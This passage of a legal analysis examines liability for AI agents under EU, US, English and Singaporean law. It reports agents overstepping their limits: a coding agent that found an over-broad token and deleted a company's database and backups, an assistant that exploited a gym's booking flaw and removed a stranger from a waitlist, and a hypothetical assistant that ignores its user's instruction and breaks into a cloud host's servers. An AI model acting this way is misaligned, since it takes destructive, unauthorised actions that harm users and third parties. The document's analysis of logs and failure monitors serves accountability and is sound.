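Article 15 of the PLD prevents a manufacturer from limiting or excluding its liability to the injured person by contract, and recital 56 also rules out national ceilings on the amount. The ban on contractual limits matters most when the injured person is the customer. If a homeowner's own agent floods her kitchen, a term that caps its maker's liability at $120 does not limit her PLD claim. The cap may still apply if the same agent wastes €5,000 on useless purchases, because that loss is purely economic and the PLD does not cover it. Companies can still cap their liability to each other.

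An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to sue ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

### Careful and careless manufacturers

Some members of IMDA's group objected that strict liability treats careful and careless companies alike, although careful ones should have fewer accidents to pay for. The objection also has less force under the PLD, because a provider has to pay only if the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect, which testing makes less likely.

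Recital 2 also justifies liability without fault as a way to divide the risks of modern technology fairly, not as a punishment. On this reasoning, the provider should bear the cost of floods because it earns money from the agent and can spread that cost over all its customers, while the flat owner earns nothing from the agent and never agreed to live next to it.

However, the PLD weakens the incentive to take care by excluding most of the loss. Under it, the provider owes €20,000 to the flat owner and nothing to the printing works. The €6,000 safety check, which cuts the annual chance of a flood by two percentage points, therefore reduces the provider's expected liability under the PLD by only €400 a year. The provider has a reason to add the check only if it also expects the printing works to prove negligence, or if its customers insist.

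### When the new rules begin

The PLD applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, so neither the old rules nor the new ones would have covered products launched that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

Products supplied before the PLD applies stay under the 1985 rules (Article 21), so the PLD may not cover many agents already in use. Recital 40 treats a product as newly supplied when an update, or an AI system's continued learning, substantially modifies it. A pump agent launched in 2025 could therefore come under the PLD after a major upgrade but not after a routine fix. It is less clear which rules apply when a new customer subscribes in 2027 to an agent that has been online since 2025, because the relevant date for a product such as a kettle is when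 that individual kettle went on sale, and a cloud service has no individual copies.

Because the PLD is a directive, each member state has to pass its own law, and most are late or nearly late. In August, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had draft laws, and seven had taken first steps. It knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

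Germany has since joined the first group, which now has at least four members. Januschewsky reports that the German parliament passed the law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on the 27th. Nicolas (2026) describes it in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* as the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989.

Austria's justice ministry published a draft on 23 October, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Bulgaria's draft had not reached parliament by 27 November. Wolf Theiss says the Bulgarian rules are meant to apply retroactively if parliament adopts them after the deadline.

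A victim cannot rely directly on a directive against a private company. If the flat were in Vienna and Austria implemented the PLD late, she would have to use the existing 1988 law, which the courts would interpret in line with the PLD as far as the 1988 wording allows. She might also seek compensation from the state for its delay. Great Britain has no duty to adopt the PLD. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 follows the 1985 directive and defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is uncertain whether the Act covers cloud software.

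### Three kinds of defect in American law

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law. Most courts distinguish three kinds of defect, which the American Law Institute set out in its 1998 Restatement. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the manufacturer took all possible care. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. It has a warning defect if better instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

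Liability for manufacturing defects requires no proof of fault, but it seldom fits software because every customer normally gets the program that the company intended to supply. The flat owner would more likely claim that the pump agent had a design defect because it lacked the €6,000 safety check. She would then have to show that the check was feasible and worth its cost, which is close to proving negligence. Courts in some states instead ask what safety an ordinary consumer would expect, which is closer to the PLD's test.

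American law, however, covers more of the flood damage. A business can generally claim for damage that a defective product does to its other property, so the printing works could sue for its ruined machines. American law usually excludes purely financial losses, as European law does.

An American claimant first has to persuade the court that software is a product. The best-known ruling on this for generative AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in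 the conversations.

This resembles the PLD's distinction between software and information, and it should favour claims about agents, because a mistaken payment or an open valve is easier to separate from speech than a conversation. Judge Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker because she alleged that Google had helped build its technology into the app. A model developer could face the same argument when someone else's agent causes harm.

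The ruling has limited authority because the judge had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, and other courts do not have to follow the decision. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026, along with several similar ones, so no jury or appeals court will decide it. The Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI also includes strict product-liability claims and could let the California courts answer the question.

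### Proposals in Congress

The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. A deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it contrary to its intended purpose.

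The division is similar to the PLD's. The property manager would not fall under the rule for developers if it used the pump agent as sold, but would if it connected the agent to the sprinklers in a way that substantially changed the agent. Two of the bill's four grounds for liability require proof of carelessness, so developers have less cause for concern than the word "product" might suggest. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

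Hawley has meanwhile turned to agents that hack into other people's systems. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, he called agents "a product" whose makers should be responsible if they made it recklessly. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that his planned bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The law professor Paul Ohm told the hearing that existing tort law was flexible enough to deal with AI, but urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking.

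Unlike the PLD, Hawley's plan would apply to a deployer that uses an agent exactly as sold. But recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, let alone a defect, so the plan would mainly help victims of the worst conduct. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is aimed more directly at people like the flat owner. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

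## Proving who caused the harm and dividing the loss

A victim who sues for negligence or over a defective product has to connect her loss to something a particular company did or made. If several companies are liable, a court may also have to decide how much each pays. AI agents make both tasks harder, because one harmful action can depend on choices by everyone who supplied or used the agent.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

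PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026, PocketOS's coding agent erased the company's main database and the backups with one request. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The cloud company Railway hosted the database, and Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

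Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. It was trying to fix an unrelated problem, decided that deletion would help, and found an access token (a password for software) on the user's computer. The token gave access to the whole Railway account. Railway also offers narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab admits that its system did not make the right choice obvious. Someone who deletes a database through Railway's website has 48 hours to undo it, but the API that the agent used deleted the database immediately. Railway later recovered the data and added the same 48-hour delay to the API.

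The model chose a destructive step, and Cursor's software did not stop it. PocketOS had a powerful token where the agent could access it, and Railway's API carried out the request with no way to undo it. If any one of these had been different, PocketOS would probably have kept its database. The user's instruction was also a cause, but only in the weak sense that it started the task.

The people involved disagreed about which cause mattered. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane blamed the agent, Railway's API and the AI industry's marketing. Critics told him that his company had given the agent too much access. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." That is a fair answer to a charge of recklessness, but a court could still ask why the token was stored where the agent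 could find it.

### When several acts cause one loss

Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which a defendant's conduct caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Anthropic, Cursor's maker, Railway and PocketOS could all have caused the loss under this test. That doesn't prevent a claim, because one loss can have many but-for causes, and a careless company can't escape liability by showing that others were careless too.

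The test fails when no single act was necessary for the harm. Suppose the pump agents in three neighbouring buildings all carelessly empty their tanks into the same drain on the same night. The drain can take the water from one building but overflows with two or more. Each owner can truthfully argue that the printing works would have flooded even if its own agent had not emptied its tanks.

English law addresses this through the principle of "material contribution to damage". The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, discussed the principle in a legal statement on AI in July 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that it applies where several parties carelessly contributed to one harm but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The victim then only has to show that a party contributed materially.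 Courts have mostly used the principle for industrial disease and medical negligence, but the taskforce sees no reason in principle to exclude AI.

Sometimes only one party caused the harm and nobody can tell which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit his eye. California's highest court held both liable unless one could prove that the shot was not his. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), workers had developed an asbestos cancer after several employers exposed them to the dust. The House of Lords let them claim from any employer that had carelessly increased the risk. The taskforce thinks courts could extend this approach to AI where the but-for test is impractical, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve.

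But both hunters had been careless, and so had the employers. If a flood came from either one company's bad model update or another's false river reading, and only one of the two had been careless, neither case would help the printing works find out which.

A court must also consider whether it can divide the harm by cause. If one agent floods the ground floor and another ruins the roof, each agent's owner pays for the damage that agent caused. The harm from a single flood with three causes is indivisible, because nobody can tell which of the water damage came from the model and which from the missing technician.

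The taskforce considers the problems of proof with AI "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields. Some members of IMDA's group took the same view, while others thought AI raised unique problems. These members pointed out that an expert can examine ordinary code line by line, but a fault in a trained model may lie in its data. Nobody can say exactly how many examples a model needs to be trained properly, or how varied they must be.

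It is hard to prove that a developer trained its model badly, but most victims can avoid making that claim. PocketOS, for example, could show, without explaining why the model deleted its database, that a 48-hour delay on deletion would have saved it.

### When one party cannot pay

The printing works in the earlier example lost €1,000,000. Suppose a court finds three parties careless and assigns 20% of the fault to the model developer, 50% to the system provider and 30% to the property manager who deployed the agent. The system provider is insolvent and pays nothing. The other two can each afford the whole sum.

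| Rule | Printing works receives | Developer pays | Manager pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | €1,000,000 | Up to €1,000,000, as the victim chooses | The rest |
| Several-only liability | €500,000 | €200,000 | €300,000 |
| Missing share reallocated in proportion | €1,000,000 | €400,000 | €600,000 |

Under several-only liability, each party owes only its own share, so the printing works loses the provider's €500,000. Reallocation divides that missing sum between the solvent parties in the ratio of their fault, 20 to 30:

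*Developer: €200,000 + (20/50 × €500,000) = €400,000*

*Manager: €300,000 + (30/50 × €500,000) = €600,000*

Under joint and several liability, the developer might have to pay for the whole loss despite bearing only 20% of the fault. This can look unfair, but the 20% measures its share of the blame, not how much of the flood it caused, and without its carelessness there might have been no flood. The printing works was not at fault and had no say in who supplied the agent, while the manager chose the provider and the developer accepted the provider as a customer. The manager or the developer could have asked whether the provider was insured.

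That argument is stronger against the manager than against the developer, which may have thousands of customers and cannot check all their finances. The developer might respond by raising prices or turning small companies away. But several-only liability has a worse effect because it rewards solvent companies for leaving the riskiest work to partners with no money.

Some American states compromise. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the whole loss only if its share of the responsibility is more than 50%. This would not help the printing works, because neither solvent party's share comes near 50%, and making the insolvent provider liable for the whole loss would not enable it to pay.

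A victim who was partly to blame receives less under any of these rules. The taskforce gives the example of someone who follows an AI-planned driving route despite knowing it is dangerous and a safer one exists. If the printing works had ignored flood warnings and bore 10% of the blame, there would be only €900,000 to divide.

### Claims between the companies

Suppose the printing works uses joint and several liability to collect the full €1,000,000 from the developer, which then claims contribution from the manager. If the manager owes only its 30%, the developer recovers €300,000 and bears €700,000. If the court also divides the insolvent provider's share between the two, the developer recovers €600,000 and bears €400,000, as it would under reallocation.

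The two rules still differ in who has to pursue payment. If the manager has only €400,000 in assets, joint and several liability lets the printing works collect everything from the developer, who bears the shortfall. Under a single round of reallocation, the printing works gets €400,000 from each and is €200,000 short.

A company may also have to pay first even if it was not careless. English hospitals, for example, owe patients a duty of safe treatment that they cannot delegate, so the taskforce thinks a hospital would probably be liable for harm caused by an AI system even if using it was reasonable. In *New tech, old law part 2*, Shoosmiths expects a hospital trust to consider claiming a contribution from the developer.

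A liability cap in the manager's contract with the system provider may limit what the manager can recover from the provider. But the manager has no contract with the model developer, so the developer can't rely on the cap in its own contract with the provider to limit the manager's claim.

IMDA's group considered naming one party in advance to pay compensation and then recover shares from the others. That party would be chosen for its wealth or its closeness to the victim. Victims would not have to wait for suppliers to resolve a technical dispute. The group expected that choosing the party would be difficult, and the scheme would achieve little if the law chose a start-up with no insurance.

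Under the PLD, all the manufacturers and other operators liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the owner of the flooded flat can collect her €20,000 from the system provider alone. The property manager was careless too, but under Article 13 that does not reduce what the provider owes her. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that a manufacturer or other operator that pays can use national law to pursue the others liable for the same damage.

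The PLD makes an exception for small software companies. According to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*, a micro or small company that makes a software component can restrict, by contract, the final manufacturer's right to recover from it. Suppose an eight-person company wrote the code that matches commands to valves, and the system provider agreed not to claim against it. If that code was defective and the provider pays the flat owner, the provider bears the whole €20,000. The waiver does not bind the flat owner, who can still sue the small company directly.

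This exception protects small firms from ruinous claims by their customers without affecting the victim's rights. But it depends on agreement, so a small firm with little bargaining power may not get it.

### Records of what the agent did

All these percentages depend on evidence, which usually lies with several companies.

| Question | Evidence | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Tool calls, replies and times | System provider and tool providers |
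| What had it been told? | Standing instructions, the user's prompts, documents it read | System provider and deployer |
| Which software was running? | Versions of the model and agent, settings, recent updates | Model developer and system provider |
| What could it do? | Permissions, tokens, approvals | Deployer and tool providers |
| Who was acting? | Identity of the agent and the person behind it | Whoever issued the login or token |

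Because the token was valid, Railway's API treated the agent's request as it would have treated a command typed by an engineer. A log of that request might prove that someone with the right token deleted the database, but not that an agent did.

*Acting with AI*, published in June 2026, proposes a method for dividing responsibility between the user and those who designed and supplied the agent. A court would look at the step that caused the harm and use the log to answer four questions. Did the user set an overall goal? Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the step within the agent's permissions? And did it cross a high-risk boundary without anyone's confirmation, for instance by being irreversible or affecting an outsider?

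The paper applies this to a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The log would probably connect the sponsorship to his goal, but he had never approved a sponsorship as a way to achieve it. Under the paper's approach, the first candidate for liability would therefore be whoever let the agent make such commitments without a spending limit or a confirmation step. The user would have less protection if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority. If the agent had instead pursued an aim of its own, unrelated to his request, the developer would be strictly liable for a design defect.

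This is a practical way to separate the user's share from the suppliers' share, but it helps much less in dividing the suppliers' share among them. The paper says that the developer, tool provider or deployer may be liable for the missing spending limit, but not how to choose between them. The comparison with a human contractor is also incomplete, because a contractor pays for his own wrongs, while someone has to decide that the developer will pay for the software's.

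The companies most likely to be sued also control the logs. *Acting with AI* would let courts draw an adverse inference from missing or selective records, which means assuming that the full records would have hurt the company that should have kept them. Under its proposal, courts could also require that company to disprove its fault. This approach resembles the PLD's presumption against a defendant that fails to disclose evidence, but it works only against a party to the case. If the missing record belongs to a tool provider that nobody has sued, it would be unfair to hold the gap against the system provider.

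### What an agent writes about its reasons

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and some explain their actions afterwards. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote that it had "violated every principle I was given". ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* reproduces part of this confession, including the safety rule the agent said it had broken. That rule concerned destructive commands in git, a program for managing source code, but the agent had deleted the database through Railway's API. The confession may therefore be a poor account of the cause, even if it is plausible as an apology.

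IMDA's paper explains that a model produces explanations of its decisions in the same way as any other output. These explanations are not a direct record of how it reached a decision, and may leave out steps. Reasoning written before the act is usually better evidence than a confession written afterward, because the agent may have used that reasoning to choose what to do. Even then, it is safer to treat the reasoning as a lead to check against the tool calls.

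An expert could test what caused the harm by running the same task again with one thing changed. Suppose the agent deletes the database in 8 of 100 runs with the original instructions and in 2 of 100 with a clearer warning. That suggests the wording mattered, though it can't show whether the warning would have prevented this particular deletion. The expert would also need the same model version, files and tool responses, so the test may be impossible once the developer has retired the model.

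### A formula for responsibility

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want to build this kind of comparison into agents from the start. Provenance here means a record that connects an outcome to the components and parties that produced it. Their May 2026 proposal defines a party's causal contribution as a difference between two probabilities:

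*contribution = P(harm) − P(harm if the party's relevant decisions are neutralised)*

Suppose that repeated runs of the pump agent's task end in a flood 80% of the time. With a model that asks before taking irreversible steps, the figure falls to 60%. With the system provider's safety check it falls to 30%, and with the manager's technician to 50%. The contributions are 0.2 for the developer, 0.5 for the provider and 0.3 for the manager. (They add up to more than 0.8 because the precautions overlap.)

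Each party's responsibility is proportional to its contribution, or zero if it could not reasonably have foreseen the harm. Any remainder goes to institutions, such as regulators or certifiers, that could have closed the gap but did not. If all three parties could have foreseen the flood and there is no remainder, their shares are 20%, 50% and 30%.

The "responsibility tensor" is a three-way table of parties, harms and kinds of responsibility. Hu and colleagues discuss eight kinds, including law, ethics and professionalism. For a single flood and two kinds, it might look like this:

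| Party | Standards (weight 0.6) | Practice (weight 0.4) | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| System provider | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Property manager | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The developer's overall share, for example, is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20, or 20%. Swapping the two weights lowers its share to 15% and raises the provider's to 55%, which moves €50,000 of the printing works' loss from the developer to the provider even though the facts of the flood are the same.

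Hu and colleagues accept that people will disagree about the weights and think it better that they do so openly, which is a good reason to publish the weights. But their formula requires shares to follow causal contribution, so changing the weights should not change the shares. Someone would have to adjust the other entries to keep the shares the same, and the table would then add nothing to the calculation.

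Hu and colleagues also tested software that watches an agent at work and predicts whether it is about to fail. On four sets of test tasks, including web navigation and customer service, the trained monitors did much better than chance. In the web tasks, one warning sign was a badly aimed search, which typically came a quarter of the way through and so could help someone stop the agent in time. The monitors do not measure causal contribution, because they were trained to recognize patterns that come before failure and did not test what happens when one party's decisions change. Hu and colleagues attributed the badly aimed search to the developer of the agent's skill (an add-on capability), but this was their own interpretation.

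Even perfect measurements would not settle who is legally to blame. In the case of the three pump agents and the shared drain, removing any one agent leaves the flood just as likely, so each agent's contribution is zero. Under the formula, none of the three owners would be liable, although the principle of material contribution is meant to make them liable.

The formula can also assign blame to a careful party. The gravel would not have hit the garden wall without the lorry driver, and any driver can foresee that a load might damage something. His contribution is therefore large even if he tipped the gravel as a competent driver should. Negligence law would clear him because he took reasonable care, which is not part of the formula. An expert could add a test of reasonable care by comparing what each party did with what a reasonable party would have done, but a court would first have to decide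 what was reasonable.

Courts that divide a loss also consider how badly each party behaved. If the system provider knew about the valve fault and hid it, a judge may assign it more than 50% of the loss, whatever the replays show. Causal estimates would be valuable evidence but should not replace the judge's decision.

### Agents that call other agents

Evidence is harder to gather when one agent hands work to another. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes an agent from company X that passes a task to company Y's agent, which calls a third from company Z. No person chose this combination, and the deployer may not know that Y and Z were involved. She argues that the main legal rules assume a simpler arrangement. American product law treats components as parts that a manufacturer selected in advance. California's AB 316 prevents a defendant from blaming the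 AI, but it doesn't settle which of the three companies should be liable for the harm.

She wants regulators to require a log at every handoff, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which company built it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, since a log is little use if nobody can connect "agent 4417" to a company. The OpenTelemetry project has published common formats for recording agents' actions, and the US standards agency NIST has made agent identity a research priority. But no law requires companies to use logs and verifiable identities together.

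Srinivasan also asks legislators to decide how the companies share liability. Legislators could make all the companies jointly and severally liable, divide the loss by fault, or presume that the company behind the first, coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. The presumption looks best for victims like the printing works, which could sue one company without first identifying the others. That company also wrote the software that selects the other agents, so it can refuse to deal with any that keep no logs. It would still need a right to contribution from Y and Z, and could use the handoff logs as evidence for its claim.

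### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Hu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that provenance requirements favour large companies and slow useful products. They reply that the real obstacle to the adoption of agents is lack of trust, and cite research on public attitudes to self-driving cars. Greater trust might increase sales for the whole industry, but small companies would still have to pay their bills in the meantime.

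The cost also depends on what the law would require. Logging each handoff is fairly cheap. Hu and colleagues go further and want developers to test, before release, every combination of components that might run together. An agent with 10 tools has 1,013 possible combinations of two or more, and one with 20 tools has more than a million. Many will never occur, but it is difficult to know which when the agent chooses its own tools.

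Detailed logs create a privacy risk. A record of everything Alice's assistant read would include her card details and other people's messages, and if it were copied at each handoff, more companies could leak it. EU data-protection law requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it. But a victim's claim can fail if logs are deleted too early. Even for high-risk systems, the AI Act only requires companies to keep logs for six months, while a victim has three years to sue under the PLD.

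Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, since an agent's standing instructions may be most of what distinguishes it from a competitor's product. IMDA's group expected claimants to have trouble obtaining developers' code. A court can limit who sees such material, but a victim claiming €3,000 for a damaged wall can't afford the expert needed to read it. Some of the group suggested simpler, faster procedures for consumers' AI disputes, which would suit small claims better than fully reconstructing the agent's behaviour.

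For larger claims, each company could keep its own detailed records and pass on only a reference number and a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes to the records. A court could then order the companies to produce the few relevant entries. Most private data and trade secrets would stay with the companies that hold them, but the arrangement would work only if every company in the chain kept its records for as long as a victim could sue.

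## One accident followed through every rule

The gravel order, the pump flood and the recruitment agent each suit a particular rule. Following one accident through all the rules makes it easier to see which losses none of them covers. IMDA's case of Alice and her personal assistant works well for this because it involves a consumer, several suppliers and two groups of victims.

### A class that opens at midnight

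In IMDA's story, a company called Y sells the assistant to the public for daily tasks such as restaurant bookings. Alice gives the assistant a link to a document with her name, phone number and card details. A cloud host, Z, stores the document.

Z is down for maintenance when bookings for Alice's class open at midnight. The assistant ignores her instruction to ask first and breaks into Z's servers to get the document. This prolongs Z's downtime and exposes other customers' documents. Identity thieves use those documents to steal from some of the customers.

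Something similar reportedly happened in Australia in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*, a man called Andrew was using OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, with Anthropic's Claude as its model. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes how the assistant found a flaw in his gym's booking system and used it to book classes months beyond the normal limit. When Andrew asked it to move him up a waiting list, it removed a stranger who was ahead of him, which moved him from fourth place to third. He asked the assistant to undo this, but it could not.

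The published details seem to come largely from Andrew and the assistant's own messages, so they need some caution. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government cybersecurity agency, took the report seriously enough to issue advice the next day. ASD (2026) told individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to approve their actions, and told online services to check properly who is using them.

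The stranger at the gym lost only a place in a queue, while Z and its customers lost money. But the gym looks more careless than Z, because the gym's system apparently let one customer cancel another's place, while Z had industry-standard security. Andrew is also harder to excuse than Alice. He works for a company that sells AI products, and if he knew how the assistant had made the earlier bookings, he had a warning that Alice didn't.

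### Careful parties and a loss all the same

IMDA's group accepted that the break-in could have happened even if everyone behind the assistant had taken reasonable care, because guardrails are still imperfect, especially for general-purpose agents. In that case, Z and its customers would have no claim under Singapore's law of negligence.

Z is a victim, but it also runs a system that agents use. The group asked whether such companies should now take precautions specifically against agents, such as a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep software out). A court that expected this of Z could reduce Z's compensation, and Z might also be liable to the customers whose documents leaked. The group thought the answer might change as agents become more common.

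Singapore has no general product liability law for the victims to use instead. Its strict liability rules cover narrow matters, such as consumer goods that do not meet safety standards, and the group warned against extending them to AI without further study.

Some members looked to a much older form of strict liability. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water escaped from a reservoir and flooded a neighbouring mine, and the House of Lords held the reservoir's owner liable without proof of carelessness. These members found the escape of a dangerous thing a useful analogy for an agent's unexpected behaviour, but others were reluctant to call agents dangerous. The analogy suits an assistant that leaves its task and enters someone else's servers. However, the English rule protects land, so a court would have to extend it considerably to cover a cloud host's lost income.

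The group also considered a new strict liability regime, under which Z could claim against either the developer or Y, and the two would then divide the compensation according to how much each controlled. Supporters thought this would spare victims a technical dispute, would give companies a reason to limit what their products can do, and might make people more confident about using agents.

Opponents feared that users who never had to pay would become careless. That concern barely applies to Alice, who had given clear instructions and was asleep. It applies more to Andrew, who asked a capable agent to get him past other people in a queue.

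The compromises the group discussed would lead to different results in Alice's case. Strict liability for high-risk uses would probably give the victims nothing, because few people would call booking a class high-risk. A rule for products sold to consumers would cover the assistant. If the law covered only victims one step away from the agent, Z could claim but its customers could not, because the harm reached them through Z. A two-step limit would let the customers claim too.

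American courts may be no more willing to adopt strict liability. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo predicts courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Another law professor, Anat Lior, thinks leading developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy their models may deserve a share.

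### The same night under EU law

IMDA's group did not analyse EU law. The answers below apply the AI Act and the PLD to the group's facts, as if both were fully in force. No court or regulator has ruled on such a case.

Booking a class is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, but Y's terms do not exclude high-risk uses. They permit "daily activities" and forbid only illegal ones. A parent could use the assistant to choose between applicants for a nanny job, which looks like recruitment, a high-risk use. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, Y might therefore owe all the duties of the provider of a high-risk system.

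Alice is not a deployer, because she uses the assistant privately. IMDA's group briefly considered treating her as one because she sets the assistant's goals and limits, but decided to treat her as a user. A fitness instructor who used the assistant to book rooms for her business would be a deployer, but this would add little to her duties unless the assistant was high-risk.

The model developer has the clearest advance duty. If its model poses a systemic risk, the developer must assess and reduce the dangers of cyberattacks and loss of control. An agent that breaks into a server against its user's instructions is a small example of both. The Commission could fine a developer that had seen such behaviour in tests and ignored it, but Z and its customers would receive none of the money.

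Y's contract with Alice doesn't help the victims either. It makes her responsible for what the assistant does, but under the rule of privity Z ordinarily can't enforce a promise she made to Y. Z presumably has its own contract with Alice, because it stores her document. If that contract makes her responsible for any misuse of her account, Z could try to claim its losses from her, even though she was the least able to prevent them. Z's other customers could claim against Z, subject to any liability cap they accepted.

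If Z successfully sued Y, and Y's terms included a broad indemnity, Y might ask Alice to reimburse it. In the EU, Alice could challenge the indemnity as unfair, but the fitness instructor does not have a consumer's protection.

The PLD covers neither Z's lost income nor the leak of its customers' documents, but it could cover slightly different harm. If the break-in had destroyed a customer's family photographs, she could claim the cost of restoring them. If the identity theft had given someone a medically recognised psychological illness, he could claim for the illness and for resulting losses such as missed wages, but still not for the stolen money. He would have a good argument that the assistant was defective, since the public is entitled to expect a booking assistant not to break into other people's systems, but it would be harder to prove that the leak caused his illness.

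The victims must rely on other laws for the rest of the damage. Z can try a negligence claim under national law, though purely financial loss may again be an obstacle. Its customers may also have a claim under data-protection law.

### Changing one fact at a time

**The agent screens job applicants.** Suppose an employer uses Y's assistant to rank applicants, and the assistant breaks into Z's servers to get the applicants' certificates. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, so the provider's duties fall on Y or, if Y has consistently excluded recruitment as a use, perhaps on the employer.

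These duties make the break-in less likely. If the companies neglect them, Z and the customers still have no claim under the PLD for the lost income or the leak, but that neglect would be useful evidence in a negligence claim. An applicant whom the agent rejected because of her race or age could claim under discrimination law. Colorado has linked such claims to the parties' roles. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 law there under which courts divide fault for some discriminatory automated decisions between the developer and the deployer.

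**The agent causes an injury.** Suppose that, in the example of Alice's class, Z also hosts the lighting controls for a block of flats. The break-in turns off the lights on a staircase, and a resident falls and breaks her wrist. Under the PLD, she can claim against Y, and perhaps the model developer, without proving that anybody was careless.

She still has to prove that the defect caused her fall. A faulty booking assistant doesn't typically cause broken wrists, so the presumption for typical damage won't help her. The companies would argue that the chain of causation from a fitness class to a dark staircase is too long, and a national court would have to decide. In negligence, she would also have to prove fault, and she would face a similar argument about foreseeability.

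**A tool returns false data.** In IMDA's version, the browser tool worked correctly. Suppose instead that the assistant uses a service to check access rights, and the service wrongly lists Alice as an administrator of Z's system. The assistant then changes settings it should not touch, causing the same downtime and leak.

The service's provider has made an obvious mistake, but the AI Act didn't require it to prevent that mistake, because the rule on written agreements applies only to suppliers of high-risk systems. The PLD still doesn't cover the losses. Z has a better negligence claim than before because it can identify a specific error, but it still has to show that the error was careless and that the service's provider owed Z a duty of care. If the resident had fallen on the stairs in this version, her claim against the service's provider could depend on whether Y or Alice had connected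 the service, as with the river-level readings.

| Version | Who had an advance duty under the AI Act? | Which victims have a claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's class | Model developer; Y only if the assistant counts as high-risk | Z: negligence, with difficulty. Customers: negligence or data-protection law. Nobody has a PLD claim for lost income or the leak |
| Job applicants | Model developer, Y and the employer; Y may drop out if it excluded recruitment | Z and customers: as for Alice's class, with any breach as evidence. Rejected applicant: discrimination law, if she can show discrimination |
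| Injury on the stairs | The same parties as for Alice's class | Resident: PLD, or negligence if she can prove fault. Z and customers: as for Alice's class |
| False data from a tool | The same parties as for Alice's class, but not the tool provider | Z and customers: as for Alice's class, with a stronger negligence claim against the tool provider |

### Four kinds of gap

In the recruitment version, the AI Act imposes duties on Y and the employer, but Z cannot claim damages under the Act even if they neglect all of them. Adding more duties would not change this. To be compensated, Z needs a right to sue for the breach, or another law that covers Z's kind of loss.

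The fall on the stairs produces the opposite result. The resident may get compensation from Y even though the AI Act probably didn't require Y to test whether its assistant would break into anything. This is less troubling, because the prospect of paying compensation gives Y a reason to test. But Y has to guess how much testing a court would think the public was entitled to expect.

Some parties fall outside every role. The service that returned false data had no duty under the AI Act and may not count as a manufacturer under the PLD if Alice connected it. The rules might cover even less of the Australian case. If OpenClaw's developers supply it outside any commercial activity, the PLD does not apply to them, and Andrew is a private user with no duties under the AI Act. Anthropic supplied the model commercially but did not build the assistant. The gym could have made its booking system safer,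 but it neither supplied nor used an agent.

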